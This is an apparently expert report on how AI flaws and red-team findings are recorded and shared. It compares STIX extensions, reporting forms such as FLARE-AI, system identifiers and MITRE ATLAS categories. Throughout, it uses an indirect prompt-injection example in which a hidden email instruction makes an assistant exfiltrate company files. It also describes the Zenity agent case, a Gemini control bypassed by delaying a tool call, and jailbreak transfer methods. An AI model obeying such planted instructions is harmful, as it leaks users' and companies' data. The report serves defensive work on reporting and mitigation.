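The claim is plausible if it means only that a TAXII server could store an AITI record and pass it on. But the recipient's software must also be built to interpret the new objects, or it may ignore them. Nguyen and colleagues describe each of the five objects in a sentence or two and do not define their fields. Two companies that built AITI from the paper would probably choose different field names, so neither's software could reliably read the other's records.

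The poster therefore shows that someone can write a red-team result in a STIX-like form. That is a modest achievement, since almost any facts can go into a JSON file (a common text format for structured data). Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the record helps anyone. They could have asked a second team to reproduce the drop to 44.41% from the published example, although that team would have had to guess epsilon first. They could also have sent the record to ordinary threat-intelligence software to see which fields survived.

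Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that AITI needs more work before it can represent complex threat intelligence. They also planned to connect CTI4AI to other attack toolkits.

### Later proposals to extend STIX

CTI4AI does not seem to have become a common reference point. Krawczyk and colleagues did not include it among the 37 references in their March 2026 review of threat intelligence for AI systems. One review is weak evidence about influence, but they also conclude that AI still lacks a widely accepted standard for categorising its weaknesses, so AITI had evidently not become one.

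At a conference in December 2025, Kim and Kim also proposed extending STIX. Their paper, *A STIX Schema Design for Interoperable Feature Sharing Among AI Security Models*, describes three ways to add information about an AI model. The simplest puts extra fields, such as the model's name and score, into an existing indicator. The second creates a new object for the model, with its version and the input features it used. The third attaches similar details to an existing observable object, such as a file.

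In Kim and Kim's proposal, however, the AI system is the detector, not the target. A company might use it to record which model flagged a file as malicious. The model object could still be a starting point for red-team reports, since it has the version field that AITI's published example lacks. A red team would have to add the model's settings, its tools and the results of the attack. Kim and Kim leave it to future work to check that their additions conform to STIX. Their first two methods also use custom fields and objects instead of the extensions OASIS recommends.

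Cisco's proposal is closer to the purpose of CTI4AI. In their December 2025 framework report, Chang and colleagues suggest extending STIX and TAXII with fields that match Cisco's catalogue of AI threats, so that existing security software could exchange information about prompt injection or attempts to poison a model. The proposal is only a short passage, with no list of fields or example record, so there is less to evaluate than in the 2022 poster.

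Part of Cisco's idea would work without new fields, because a STIX external reference can cite the identifier Cisco gives each technique. A report on the email assistant could cover both the method and the result by citing AITech-1.2 for indirect prompt injection and AISubtech-8.2.3 for data exfiltration through an agent's tools.

For this to work, each identifier must have one meaning, but Cisco's report gives some identifiers two. AITech-1.3 means multi-agent prompt injection in the main text but goal manipulation in the appendix. OB-005 is "system manipulation" in one place and "persistence" in the other. A recipient who saw only the identifier could look up the wrong attack, so a report should also give the technique's name and the catalogue version.

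The US non-profit MITRE already had a website for sharing AI incidents (MITRE, 2024). It also planned to bring existing attack tools and model scanners together on a common platform and to create vulnerability reports that others can verify and reproduce (MITRE, 2025). This resembles the first two stages of CTI4AI, but MITRE planned to work with the groups that are adapting CVE and CWE to AI. Reproducibility would be a much stricter requirement than any that Nguyen and colleagues set for AITI, and the lack of an epsilon value would be enough for their published record to fail it.

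## What do today's AI reporting forms ask for?

AI developers, security agencies and public databases already have forms for reporting AI flaws, but the forms collect very different information. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of these forms field by field before building their own, FLARE-AI. They also drew on advice from 49 experts, mainly from North American and European organisations. Academics were the largest group, with 14 people, and nine of the experts worked for AI developers.

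### Twelve forms compared

OpenAI has two of the forms, one for security researchers and one for complaints about content. Anthropic and Google have one each. The others come from security organisations, incident databases, Mozilla's 0DIN (a programme that pays for reports of AI flaws) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's entry is a framework that is not yet a public form, but some countries, including the Netherlands, use it to share information internally. Longpre and colleagues viewed the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed.

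They also listed 29 kinds of information that a report could contain, such as the date, the attacker's tactics or the policy that the system violated. The last column shows how many of these each form covers. Ranges mean that the number of fields depends on earlier answers.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd, for security flaws) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
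| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| OpenAI (content reports) | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| Mozilla 0DIN | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| AIAAIC, an incident repository | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
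| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields is a poor guide to how much information a form collects. OpenAI's form covers 11 kinds of information in seven fields, while the AI Incident Database's form covers nine in 19 fields. A form can request several facts in one text box or use several fields for one fact. FLARE-AI's top score carries less weight because the people who designed the form also wrote the list used to score it.

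Only three of the 12 forms (Anthropic's, CERT's and the AI Incident Database's) allow anonymous reports. Nine offer a way to make the report public, and eight are run by organisations that coordinate with others.

Each of the developers' four forms accepts reports only about that developer's systems. A red team with an attack that works on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI has to complete at least 17 required fields on three forms, and the total is 30 if it also reports to CERT. Before that, it has to work out whether the attack is in scope. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme, and it sends reports about harmful content elsewhere.

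### Facts that most forms leave out

Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave all other details about the system to an open text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the version, the route of access and the location, but these forms provide those details only if the reporter thinks to include them.

Even fewer forms, only CERT's and Google's, ask whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first. If the red team plans to present its attack on the email assistant at a conference next week, the developer may need to switch off outgoing messages at once and look for a better fix later. The developer has more time if nobody else knows about the attack.

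The forms that offer categories often classify different things. Google's categories describe flaws, CISA's describe impacts on the system, and the OECD's describe harms to people and property. CERT's form has no categories. A red team could fill in all four forms correctly and a researcher could still be unable to match the reports by category. Of the 12 forms, only the AI Incident Database's gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess.

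### How FLARE-AI chooses its questions

FLARE-AI begins with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the normal process stops and the reporter is directed to the appropriate authorities. The first two answers sort the report into one of four kinds. If the flaw has already caused harm, it is a security incident if an attacker could use it and a real-world incident if not. If it hasn't yet caused harm, it is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it and a hazard if not. A red team that has made the email assistant leak only a dummy file would answer no to the first question and yes to the second, and would file a vulnerability report.

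The form's later questions depend on earlier answers. Questions about attackers appear only if malicious use is plausible. A reporter who selects psychological harm sees narrower options, such as harassment. When the reporter chooses a product, the form links to the policies that the flaw may violate. At the end, it suggests who should receive the report.

The six required fields are a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. Longpre and colleagues are not entirely consistent, since elsewhere they give the number as six to eight and make contact details optional. The identifier need not be a name, so the form can allow anonymous reports.

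The optional fields are more useful to a developer who wants to reproduce the failure. They include the session identifier, reproduction steps, statistics on how reliably the failure occurs, evidence files with a description of each, and disclosure plans.

Reporters can download the result as ordinary JSON or as JSON-LD ("linked data"), a form of JSON in which field names point to published definitions and the things described can have their own web addresses. Software from different organisations can therefore check whether "author" has the same definition in two reports, or whether both reports concern the same model.

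FLARE-AI takes general fields, such as the author and description, from Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites share, and adds its own terms for matters specific to AI. The JSON-LD file also contains a copy of the plain JSON for recipients whose software cannot interpret the links.

### FLARE-AI's example report

Longpre and colleagues include an example in JSON-LD. It describes an attack that recovered the final layer of weights from commercial OpenAI models through their API.

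The example contains much more information than the published CTI4AI record. It has separate fields for the attacker's access (black-box queries), severity, affected groups, the method of discovery and the disclosure plan. The reporter intends to disclose the attack within 30 days to OpenAI and a general database of AI flaws.

The report is weakest at identifying the affected system. According to the description, the attack recovered weights from two models, ada and babbage, but the system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo. A search for ada in that field would miss the report. The version field only repeats the model name. The product field combines ChatGPT, the API and the testing playground in one value, so it does not show which one the attack used.

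Other fields show that a well-designed form can still collect poor answers. The impacts field contains only the word "documented", which doesn't describe an impact. The error in the recovered weights, the best measure of how well the attack worked, appears only in the prose. The number of queries is missing, so a reader cannot estimate what the attack would cost.

The example also has "yes" as the answer to the question about harm, although an independent observer found the attack through testing. Whether copying a company's weights in a test counts as harm is debatable, and the answer affects which questions follow, so two careful reporters could receive different forms for the same attack. After the experts complained that the phrase "real-world" was ambiguous, Longpre and colleagues changed the question to ask whether harm has already occurred. The new wording is clearer, but it still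 doesn't settle whether copying weights in a test counts.

### The 2025 template, MITRE's form and the OECD framework

FLARE-AI grew out of a template for flaw reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), by many of the same researchers. That paper followed a 2024 workshop where, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants called for standardised reports of AI flaws. The template already distinguished flaws by whether harm had occurred and whether an attacker was involved, and it had fields for the system version, the session and the policy violated. FLARE-AI turns this approach into a web form that hides questions a reporter does not need.

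MITRE's AI incident form is the longest of the 12, with 53 fields. MITRE based it on a STIX 2.1 bundle, so its records should be easier to load into existing security software than FLARE-AI's. However, the standard STIX incident object is only a stub, so MITRE presumably had to use other STIX objects or make its own additions for most of the fields. MITRE mentions four groups of information: the affected AI artifacts, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident.

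In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE's Christina Liaghati says that the organisation deliberately limited the required fields to make sharing easier. By July 2025, 15 of the form's 53 fields were required, more than on any of the other forms except CISA's. Although that is a small share of the form, it may still seem like a lot to a reporter who has only an hour.

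Despite its name, the form is also meant for red teams. In a presentation on MITRE's AI security work, Liaghati and Baker (2024) invited organisations to submit their "successful red teaming exercises" along with incidents. Each record therefore needs a label marking it as a test or a real attack, as Liaghati and Baker do for MITRE's own case studies. The word "successful" is a concern, because without records of failed attempts, readers cannot tell which systems resisted an attack.

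The main purpose of the OECD framework, by contrast, is to help governments compare harms across countries. To design it, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*) collected 88 criteria from four existing sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own monitor of AI incidents in the news, and its portal for product recalls. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others.

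Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The system's name, its version, and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. A valid report could therefore state how serious the harm was without identifying the product that caused it. Such a report may be acceptable for national statistics, but a developer could do very little with it.

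The framework has no field for an attack technique or for the attacker's access, probably because none of the four sources is a catalogue of attacks. A reporter can tick a box to indicate that someone used the system in an unintended way, and add a short explanation. Perset and colleagues let organisations that adopt the framework make more criteria mandatory, so a security agency could require the version and the steps.

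The table compares the three designs. A dash means MITRE's published summary does not mention the group, though the full 53-field form may well include it.

| Field group | FLARE-AI | MITRE's form | OECD framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporter | Identifier, with optional contact details | – | Required |
| Affected system | Required | Yes | Optional |
| Attacker | If malicious use is plausible | Yes | No separate field |
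| Steps to reproduce | Optional | – | Optional |
| Statistics on reliability | Optional | – | No |
| Harm | Kinds of impact required | Affected users | Type and severity required |
| Detection or discovery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supporting files | Optional | – | Required |
| Whether the flaw is public | Optional | No | No |

### Do conditional questions solve the problem of length?

Reporters want a short form, but recipients want enough detail to reproduce the problem. Longpre and colleagues present conditional questions as a partial solution, because reporters then see only the questions that apply to their report.

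This should help ordinary users, since someone reporting an offensive chatbot answer never has to read questions about an attacker's resources. Red teams benefit less. Someone with bad intent could use most of what they find, so most of the questions will apply. Even the shortest route through FLARE-AI has 17 fields.

FLARE-AI is quick to complete because nearly all of its fields are optional, but a report can therefore omit details the recipient needs. A report on the email assistant could fill every required field by naming the product, giving the date and stating that a hidden instruction made the assistant leak a file. It could still omit the message, the settings and the list of tools. The developer would have to write back for these, which is impossible if the reporter left no contact details. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need to follow up, and their form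 highlights useful optional fields to encourage people to fill them in. Highlighting may not be enough, because contributors to the AI Incident Database already use optional labels inconsistently.

A shared form could also use conditional logic to decide which fields are required, as CISA's and Google's forms already do to some extent. It could require steps to reproduce from anyone who reports a vulnerability but let a user who reports an incident skip them. This seems a better rule for red teams, since they have just carried out the attack and know the steps, and their tools can often record the settings automatically. The main danger is that someone with a serious but unreliable finding might give up on reporting it, so the form should also accept "tried again without success" as an answer.

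An "unknown" option involves a similar compromise. It keeps people from guessing about a closed model, but it also makes it easy to skip questions they could have answered with a little effort. Security researchers wanted the option but asked Longpre and colleagues not to make it too tempting.

The evidence that FLARE-AI's compromise works is thin. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They noticed ambiguous terms, missing "unknown" options and no place to explain uploaded files, and Longpre and colleagues fixed these problems. This is good evidence that the form became less confusing. However, Longpre and colleagues do not compare completion times or report quality with those of other forms, and they leave the effects on reporting rates and triage to future research.

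A fairly simple experiment could compare these forms. Researchers could give the same finding to several groups of red-teamers, each using a different form, and count how many people finish. Engineers who had never seen the attack could then try to reproduce it from each report. If a form doubled the number of reports but halved the share that anyone could reproduce, the developer would be no better off.

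### Sending one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI's other answer to the problem of length, one form in place of many, may prove more important. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A red team might gladly complete 30 fields once if that replaced most of this work.

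For this to work, FLARE-AI must deliver the reports, and recipients must accept them in place of their own forms. When Zhu and colleagues released the system on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Reporters could select other organisations, but for those it only produced a list of recipients and a file to download. Zhu and colleagues were still working with recipients on full delivery and gave no usage figures.

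One of the working connections leads to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's platform for handling vulnerabilities. Experts there review each report and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University. VINCE has an advantage over a form that emails one developer, because CERT can check whether other products share the weakness.

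Recipients also need the report in a form their software can use. Longpre and colleagues describe conversions to the formats of CERT, CISA and AVID, and to fields that suit CVE and CWE, but report no test of how much information these conversions preserve. They do not list a conversion to STIX, the basis of MITRE's form. Much of the work of conversion would be translating between categories.

FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy of the reports, which protects the details of unfixed flaws from theft. But researchers therefore cannot search FLARE-AI for similar attacks, and depend instead on the databases that reporters choose to notify.

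ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, announces a common format for incident reports that follows the structure of the OECD framework. Part 1 itself defines only a short record that organisations can use to tell each other where to find their databases and reporting formats. This lets several formats coexist without a central office.

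While preparing it, ETSI found that people working on AI safety and people working on AI security need fundamentally different information, so it plans a separate format for security alongside the common one. FLARE-AI tries to serve both groups with a single form whose questions change. ETSI's approach would let security teams require technical details without requiring them from everyone else. However, a finding like the email attack, which is a security flaw that also harms people, might need two reports.

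## How should a report identify the affected system?

The Claude example from Longpre and colleagues shows that a model's name alone does not identify the system that failed. The table lists the other identifying facts and what a developer cannot do without each one.

| Fact | Example | What the developer cannot do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family | Sonnet | Choose which model to test |
| Version | 3.7 | Test the same weights, or check whether a newer version still has the flaw |
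| Mode | Extended thinking (long reasoning before the answer) | Repeat the test fairly, since a model may refuse in one mode and comply in the other |
| Access route | Website, programming interface (API) or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor | Work out whose instructions, filters and tools surrounded the model |
| Location | Germany | Decide which laws apply, such as the EU's Digital Services Act |

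The access route matters most when another company's product contains the model. That company adds its own instructions and tools, so an attack that works in its product may fail in a plain API call. According to CVE Board minutes, the CVE AI Working Group believes most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

A session identifier can save the developer a lot of work, because the developer's logs may already contain the version, mode and location. Some developers wanted a form that could generate a link to the session automatically. But the identifier is useless to anyone who can't see those logs, and the developer may eventually delete them. If other companies will read the report, it needs to include the version, mode and location as well.

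### The configuration, layer by layer

The table lists what a red team should record about each part of the system, and what an outsider with only customer access can find out.

| Layer | What to record | Can an outsider know it? | Entry if unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights or snapshot | File hash, or the dated name of a hosted model | Open weights: yes. Hosted: only the name | "Exact weights unknown", plus the displayed name |
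| Provider and endpoint | Who ran the model, and the page or API address | Usually, but a product may hide whose model it uses | "Underlying model unknown", plus the product's name |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature, output limit, reasoning effort | Often through an API, rarely in an app | "Settings unknown" |
| System prompt | Full text, or a hash if the text is confidential | Rarely, unless the provider publishes it | "Text unknown" |
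| Input and output filters | Name, version and threshold | Rarely | "Filters unknown", plus what the tester saw |
| Retrieved data | The documents the model read | Only those the tester supplied or the product displays | "Other documents unknown" |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool, and what it can do without approval | Partly, from menus and the system's actions | "Other tools unknown" |
| Date and region | Times with time zone, account country, server region | The date and account country, but often not the server region | "Server region unknown" |

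Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and the system prompt contains the instructions a developer places before the user's text. A red team inside the company can usually export all these settings and attach them to the report.

An empty temperature field could mean several things, so the format needs a separate value for each:

- `unknown`: the tester could not find out.
- `default`: the tester left the provider's setting unchanged.
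- `not-applicable`: the system has no such setting.
- `withheld`: the tester knows the value but is not sharing it.

A provider that reads `default` can look up the value for that date. If it reads `unknown`, it may have to try several values.

Testers should also state how they learned each detail about the system. A version number in an API response is better evidence than a chatbot's answer to "Which model are you?", because models often get this wrong. When a tester extracts a system prompt through an attack, the model may omit or invent lines, so the report should label the text "extracted, unconfirmed".

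Filters are probably the hardest layer for an outsider to identify, because a blocked request can look the same whether the model refused it or a separate filter stopped it. The tester can still describe what happened. For example, if an answer began to appear and then vanished, an output filter probably removed it.

The most important entry for the email assistant is what its tools can do without approval, because a list of tools alone wouldn't show whether an employee must approve each message.

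### Open weights and hosted models

For an open-weight model, the tester should hash the files used in the test, because many people use compressed copies, and compression can change the model's answers.

Outsiders cannot hash a hosted model, so the best substitute is a dated snapshot, a version that the provider promises not to change. Providers may also offer a general name that always leads to their latest version, but a report that uses this name may later point to a different model from the one tested. Tags such as `latest` in Docker, a system for packaging software, have the same problem. Package-URL's *PURL Types*, a guide to naming software packages, therefore recommends a hash over a tag for Docker images.

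Even a snapshot's name does not identify the filters around the model. Longpre and colleagues point out that users often cannot see which version of online software they are using, and that a flaw may be impossible to reproduce once the provider has fixed it. If the report gives the exact time of each attempt, the provider can compare the test with its own record of changes. Testing software can save the time automatically, along with any model name that the API returns.

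### Standard names for products

Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) gives standard names to classes of computer products. MITRE's *CPE Specifications* include this name for a beta version of Internet Explorer 8:

`cpe:2.3:a:microsoft:internet_explorer:8.0.6001:beta:*:*:*:*:*:*`

The `a` means that the product is an application. The vendor, product, version and update follow. An asterisk means "any value", and a hyphen in the same place means "not applicable". Neither means "unknown", so if a red team leaves out the edition because it doesn't know which one it tested, the name will cover every edition, including those the team didn't test.

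CPE also has a language for combining names with AND, OR and NOT, which may be its most useful part for AI findings. A statement can include a check of a particular setting. MITRE's example is a computer with Windows XP and Office 2007 whose wireless card is enabled. A similar statement could limit the email finding to versions of the assistant that read outside mail and can send messages without approval. Companies could then compare the statement with their own settings.

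A package URL identifies software by where people obtain it. Ecma International's *Package-URL specification* defines seven components but requires only three: the prefix `pkg`, the type of package and its name. For a model on the sharing site Hugging Face, the version is the hash of a commit, which is a saved state of the model's files:

`pkg:huggingface/distilbert-base-uncased@043235d6088ecd3dd5fb5ca3592b6913fd516027`

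A package URL that includes the commit is nearly precise enough for a report on an open model. However, one commit can contain the same model in several file formats, and a user pointed out on GitHub that the package URL cannot distinguish them. A report should therefore also include the file's hash. Package URLs suit hosted models less well, because customers have no package to download.

Standard names help only if suppliers use them consistently. At a July 2026 forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match vulnerabilities to affected products. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), Olandt suggested putting package URLs into bills of materials and searching those.

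### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. When a component turns out to have a flaw, a company can search its lists instead of contacting every supplier. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standards for these lists, now cover AI models. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) in December.

CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* includes an example entry for a fictional text-to-speech model, with its publisher, version, architecture, training data, error rate and known limitations. The `ancestors` field identifies the base model the developers built it from. If a red team found a flaw in that base model, companies could search this field to find derived models that need testing.

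This works only if developers fill in the field. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (2025), Stalnaker examined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets because researchers knew little about how these models derive from one another.

SPDX 3.0.1 (2024) also covers AI models and datasets. Its AI profile has fields for a model's architecture, training methods, performance and the software needed to run it. Every entry must also have a licence, which is legally relevant but doesn't help anyone reproduce an attack.

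The SPDX term *hyperparameter* could easily mislead a red team. It covers only settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, so it excludes the temperature used during a test.

A report can identify the affected system by citing the serial number and version of its bill of materials, which describes what the supplier delivered. The report can then add the test settings, permissions and dates, because a finding also depends on how the tester used the system. Citing the bill of materials avoids repeating its contents, but an outsider testing a closed product may not have one to cite.

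### VEX statements and fine-tuned models

A product can contain a flawed component without being at risk, for example because it never runs the faulty code. Suppliers can explain this in a machine-readable VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which gives the status of a particular product for a particular vulnerability.

The statuses are harder to apply to a fine-tuned descendant, a model made by training an existing one further. The last column has suggestions for using them.

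| Status | Meaning for ordinary software | Suggested meaning for a fine-tuned descendant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected | The supplier recommends action | The attack worked on the descendant itself |
| Not affected | No action is necessary, for a stated reason | The attack failed in a documented test, or the product lacks something the attack needs |
| Fixed | This version contains a fix | The developer changed this descendant or its product, and the attack then failed |
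| Under investigation | The supplier does not know yet | Someone is checking the descendant, but has no result yet |

Further training can change both a base model's flaws and its protections, so an attack may work on the base model but not on a descendant, or the reverse. Engineers can often show that an ordinary program never calls a faulty function, but nobody can reliably identify the weights behind a jailbreak and show that fine-tuning has removed the problem. A claim about whether a descendant is affected therefore has to be based on tests.

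Claims about the product around the model can be firmer, for example that an assistant has no way to send anything out.

"Fixed" is especially easy to misread because a fix may not reach every copy of a model. When a developer releases safer weights for a base model, models already derived from it are still based on the old ones. If the developer instead adds a filter to its hosted service, the filter doesn't cover downloaded copies.

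FLARE-AI's proposed conversion to VEX could add to the confusion. Longpre and colleagues list its status indicators as exploited, investigating and remediated. "Exploited" suggests that someone has used the flaw, whereas VEX's term "affected" means only that the product has it.

### Evidence that attacks transfer

An attack transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. In an example from *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), an automated tool called AutoDAN generated a jailbreak for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The same prompt drew an unsafe answer from OPT-125m, which has about 1/560 as many parameters.

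The example is weaker evidence of transfer than the large difference in size suggests, because OPT-125m is a base model without safety training and might have answered the harmful request without any jailbreak. A report that claims transfer should also show how each model responded to the request without the jailbreak.

*SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, reports that the most transferable method succeeded about 43% of the time on average when its attacks were moved to other models. The method exploits how language models continue from an opening word such as "sure". This success rate is high enough to justify warning other developers, but too low to assume that their models are affected.

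Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that how well a jailbreak transfers depends on how strong it is against the original model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They also trained one model on another's answers to harmless prompts, and attacks made on the trained model then transferred better to the model that supplied the answers. Training on a model's answers alone can therefore produce a useful stand-in for it, and a bill of materials that lists only inherited weights would miss this connection.

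A report should also specify whether the attack targets a model's input data or its internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) finds that attacks on input data can transfer to other models, while attacks on internal representations fail to transfer. A developer needs to know which kind it is before spending time on a test.

### How to record transfer

A report should put each relevant system into one of three groups: tested and affected, tested and unaffected, or untested. Suppose a red team tries the email attack on several assistants. The names and results here are invented:

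| System | Group | Result or reason for concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant A, sends without approval | Tested and affected | The original message worked in 14 of 20 attempts |
| Assistant A, requires approval | Tested and unaffected | No file left in 20 attempts, but the assistant tried to send one in 13 |
| Assistant B, different model | Tested and affected | The original message failed in 20 attempts; a reworded one worked in 5 of 20 |
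| Assistant C, same model as A | Untested | It has similar tools, but the team had no access |

The report should explain the second result. The approval step stopped the theft, but the model still followed the hidden instruction. A company that reads only "unaffected" might remove the approval step and become vulnerable.

The attack method also worked on Assistant B, but only with different wording. A developer that tried only the original message would conclude that its product was safe, so the report should state whether the team reused the attack unchanged or adapted it.

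If the attack later works on Assistant C, the red team will have found another affected product, but no evidence that the attack transfers between models, because A and C use the same model. This is another reason to record the underlying model whenever the tester can identify it.

The untested group should include only systems that the team has a specific reason to suspect, such as those that share a model with the tested system or are known to descend from it. Listing every other model on the market would not help readers.

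Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they were unsure whether to select every affected model or indicate how widespread the flaw was. Listing models individually is better, because a developer that reads "widespread" cannot tell whether anyone tested its model. Any system missing from the report counts as untested, and databases that import the report should never record it as "not affected".

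## How should a report describe the attack so that others can recognise it?

A report should have separate fields for the attack method, which developers need, and for signs of the attack that security teams can search for. The label "indirect prompt injection" helps the maker of an untested product such as Assistant C, but security teams can't find the attack by searching their logs for that phrase. They can search for the hash of a malicious file, but the hash doesn't show how the attack works.

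### Tactics, techniques and case studies in ATLAS

For naming the method, the most useful catalogue is ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Krawczyk and colleagues count it among the two most mature and reliable sources they reviewed, along with the AI Incident Database. The data file for release 2026.07, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has four main kinds of entry:

- Tactic: what the attacker wants at one stage, such as Initial Access or Exfiltration (getting data out). There are 16.
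- Technique: a way of achieving it, such as LLM Prompt Injection. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques.
- Mitigation: a defence, such as having a person approve an agent's actions.
- Case study: a real attack or a test, usually told as a series of steps.

Each entry has an identifier. AML.T0051 is prompt injection, for example, and AML.T0051.001 is its indirect form. The email attack takes five steps:

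| Step | Tactic | Technique | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The outsider emails the employee | Initial Access | AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Demonstrated |
| 2. The email hides the instruction, for example in white text | Defense Evasion | AML.T0068, LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Demonstrated |
| 3. The employee requests a summary, and the assistant follows the instruction | Execution | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated |
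| 4. The assistant searches company files | Collection | AML.T0085.001, Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Demonstrated |
| 5. The assistant emails files to the outsider | Exfiltration | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized |

A report should give the tactic as well as the technique, because the same technique can serve different purposes. In MITRE's case studies, fooling a model (AML.T0015) counts as Defense Evasion when researchers get malware past a detector, and as Initial Access when a man in a wig uses forged licences to pass an identity check for unemployment benefits.

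Two careful people may still choose different techniques for the same step. MITRE has another sub-technique, AML.T0051.002, for injections that a user's action sets off, and the employee's request for a summary is arguably such an action. A short reason next to each identifier would help readers who disagree. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, one of the classification schemes used with the AI Incident Database already lets annotators state their confidence in a label and cite the text that supports it.

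The last column of the table comes from a field that MITRE added in 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three values:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users of the ATLAS website can filter techniques by maturity, which *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents as a way to set priorities. But maturity describes the technique in general, so "Realized" in step 5 means that someone has stolen data through some agent's tools, not that anyone has attacked this assistant.

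At least one of the values also appears to be wrong. MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing as only Feasible, although the same entry describes frauds with real victims and cites one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A report should therefore record separately whether anyone has used this particular attack.

As with Cisco's catalogue, a report should give the ATLAS release number alongside each identifier, because names can change between releases. MITRE renamed AML.T0053 from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025, and ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases. Many ATLAS entries link to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Version 20 of ATT&CK also includes AI-focused techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), so a report may need to name the catalogue as well as the release.

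### What the case studies add

The case study closest to the email attack is AML.CS0037, in which researchers from the security firm Zenity built a customer-service agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent watched an inbox, looked up each customer's history and emailed a suitable consultant. The researchers used prompts to find out which tools and data it had, and then to make it retrieve private customer records and email them out. MITRE notes that Microsoft fixed the problem and that the original prompts no longer work, but that other prompts might.

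The Zenity agent started work when an email arrived, while the assistant in the example waits for the employee to request a summary. So training employees to be careful with suspicious mail might help a little with the assistant, but it would not protect the agent.

MITRE records each step of a case study with a tactic, a technique, a description and a pointer to the next step. This format is a good model for a red-team report, but the report should also mark each step as observed or merely possible. In a case study of MathGPT, an app that used GPT-3 to write and run code for maths problems, the attacker obtained the app's secret API key. The next step is using the key to run up costs, which the attacker could have done but did not. Software that reads only the tactic and technique identifiers would record financial harm that never happened.

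Three ATLAS mitigations fit the email assistant: human approval of actions (AML.M0029), limits on tools after the model has read untrusted text (AML.M0030), and checks on each tool's inputs and outputs (AML.M0033). A report can cite all three, but it should state which ones the red team tested.

Google's Gemini had a control that blocked sensitive tools in the same turn of a conversation as untrusted text. In a test by the security blog Embrace the Red, a planted instruction bypassed this control by delaying the tool call until the next turn. A developer who saw AML.M0030 in a report and implemented that mitigation the same way would still be exposed.

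### Why one label cannot replace another

OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of ten common risks in applications built on language models. The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues that sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, classifies vulnerabilities both by effect and by stage of development.

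| Scheme | What it classifies | Label for the email attack | What the label leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | The attacker's steps | The five techniques above | Why the product allowed them |
| AVID, effect view | The kind of risk: security, ethics or performance | Security, perhaps "information leak" | The method |
| AVID, lifecycle view | One of six stages, from business planning to deployment | Deployment | The method and the harm |
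| OWASP list, 2025 | Common risks in applications | LLM01, Prompt Injection; LLM06, Excessive Agency | The order of events |
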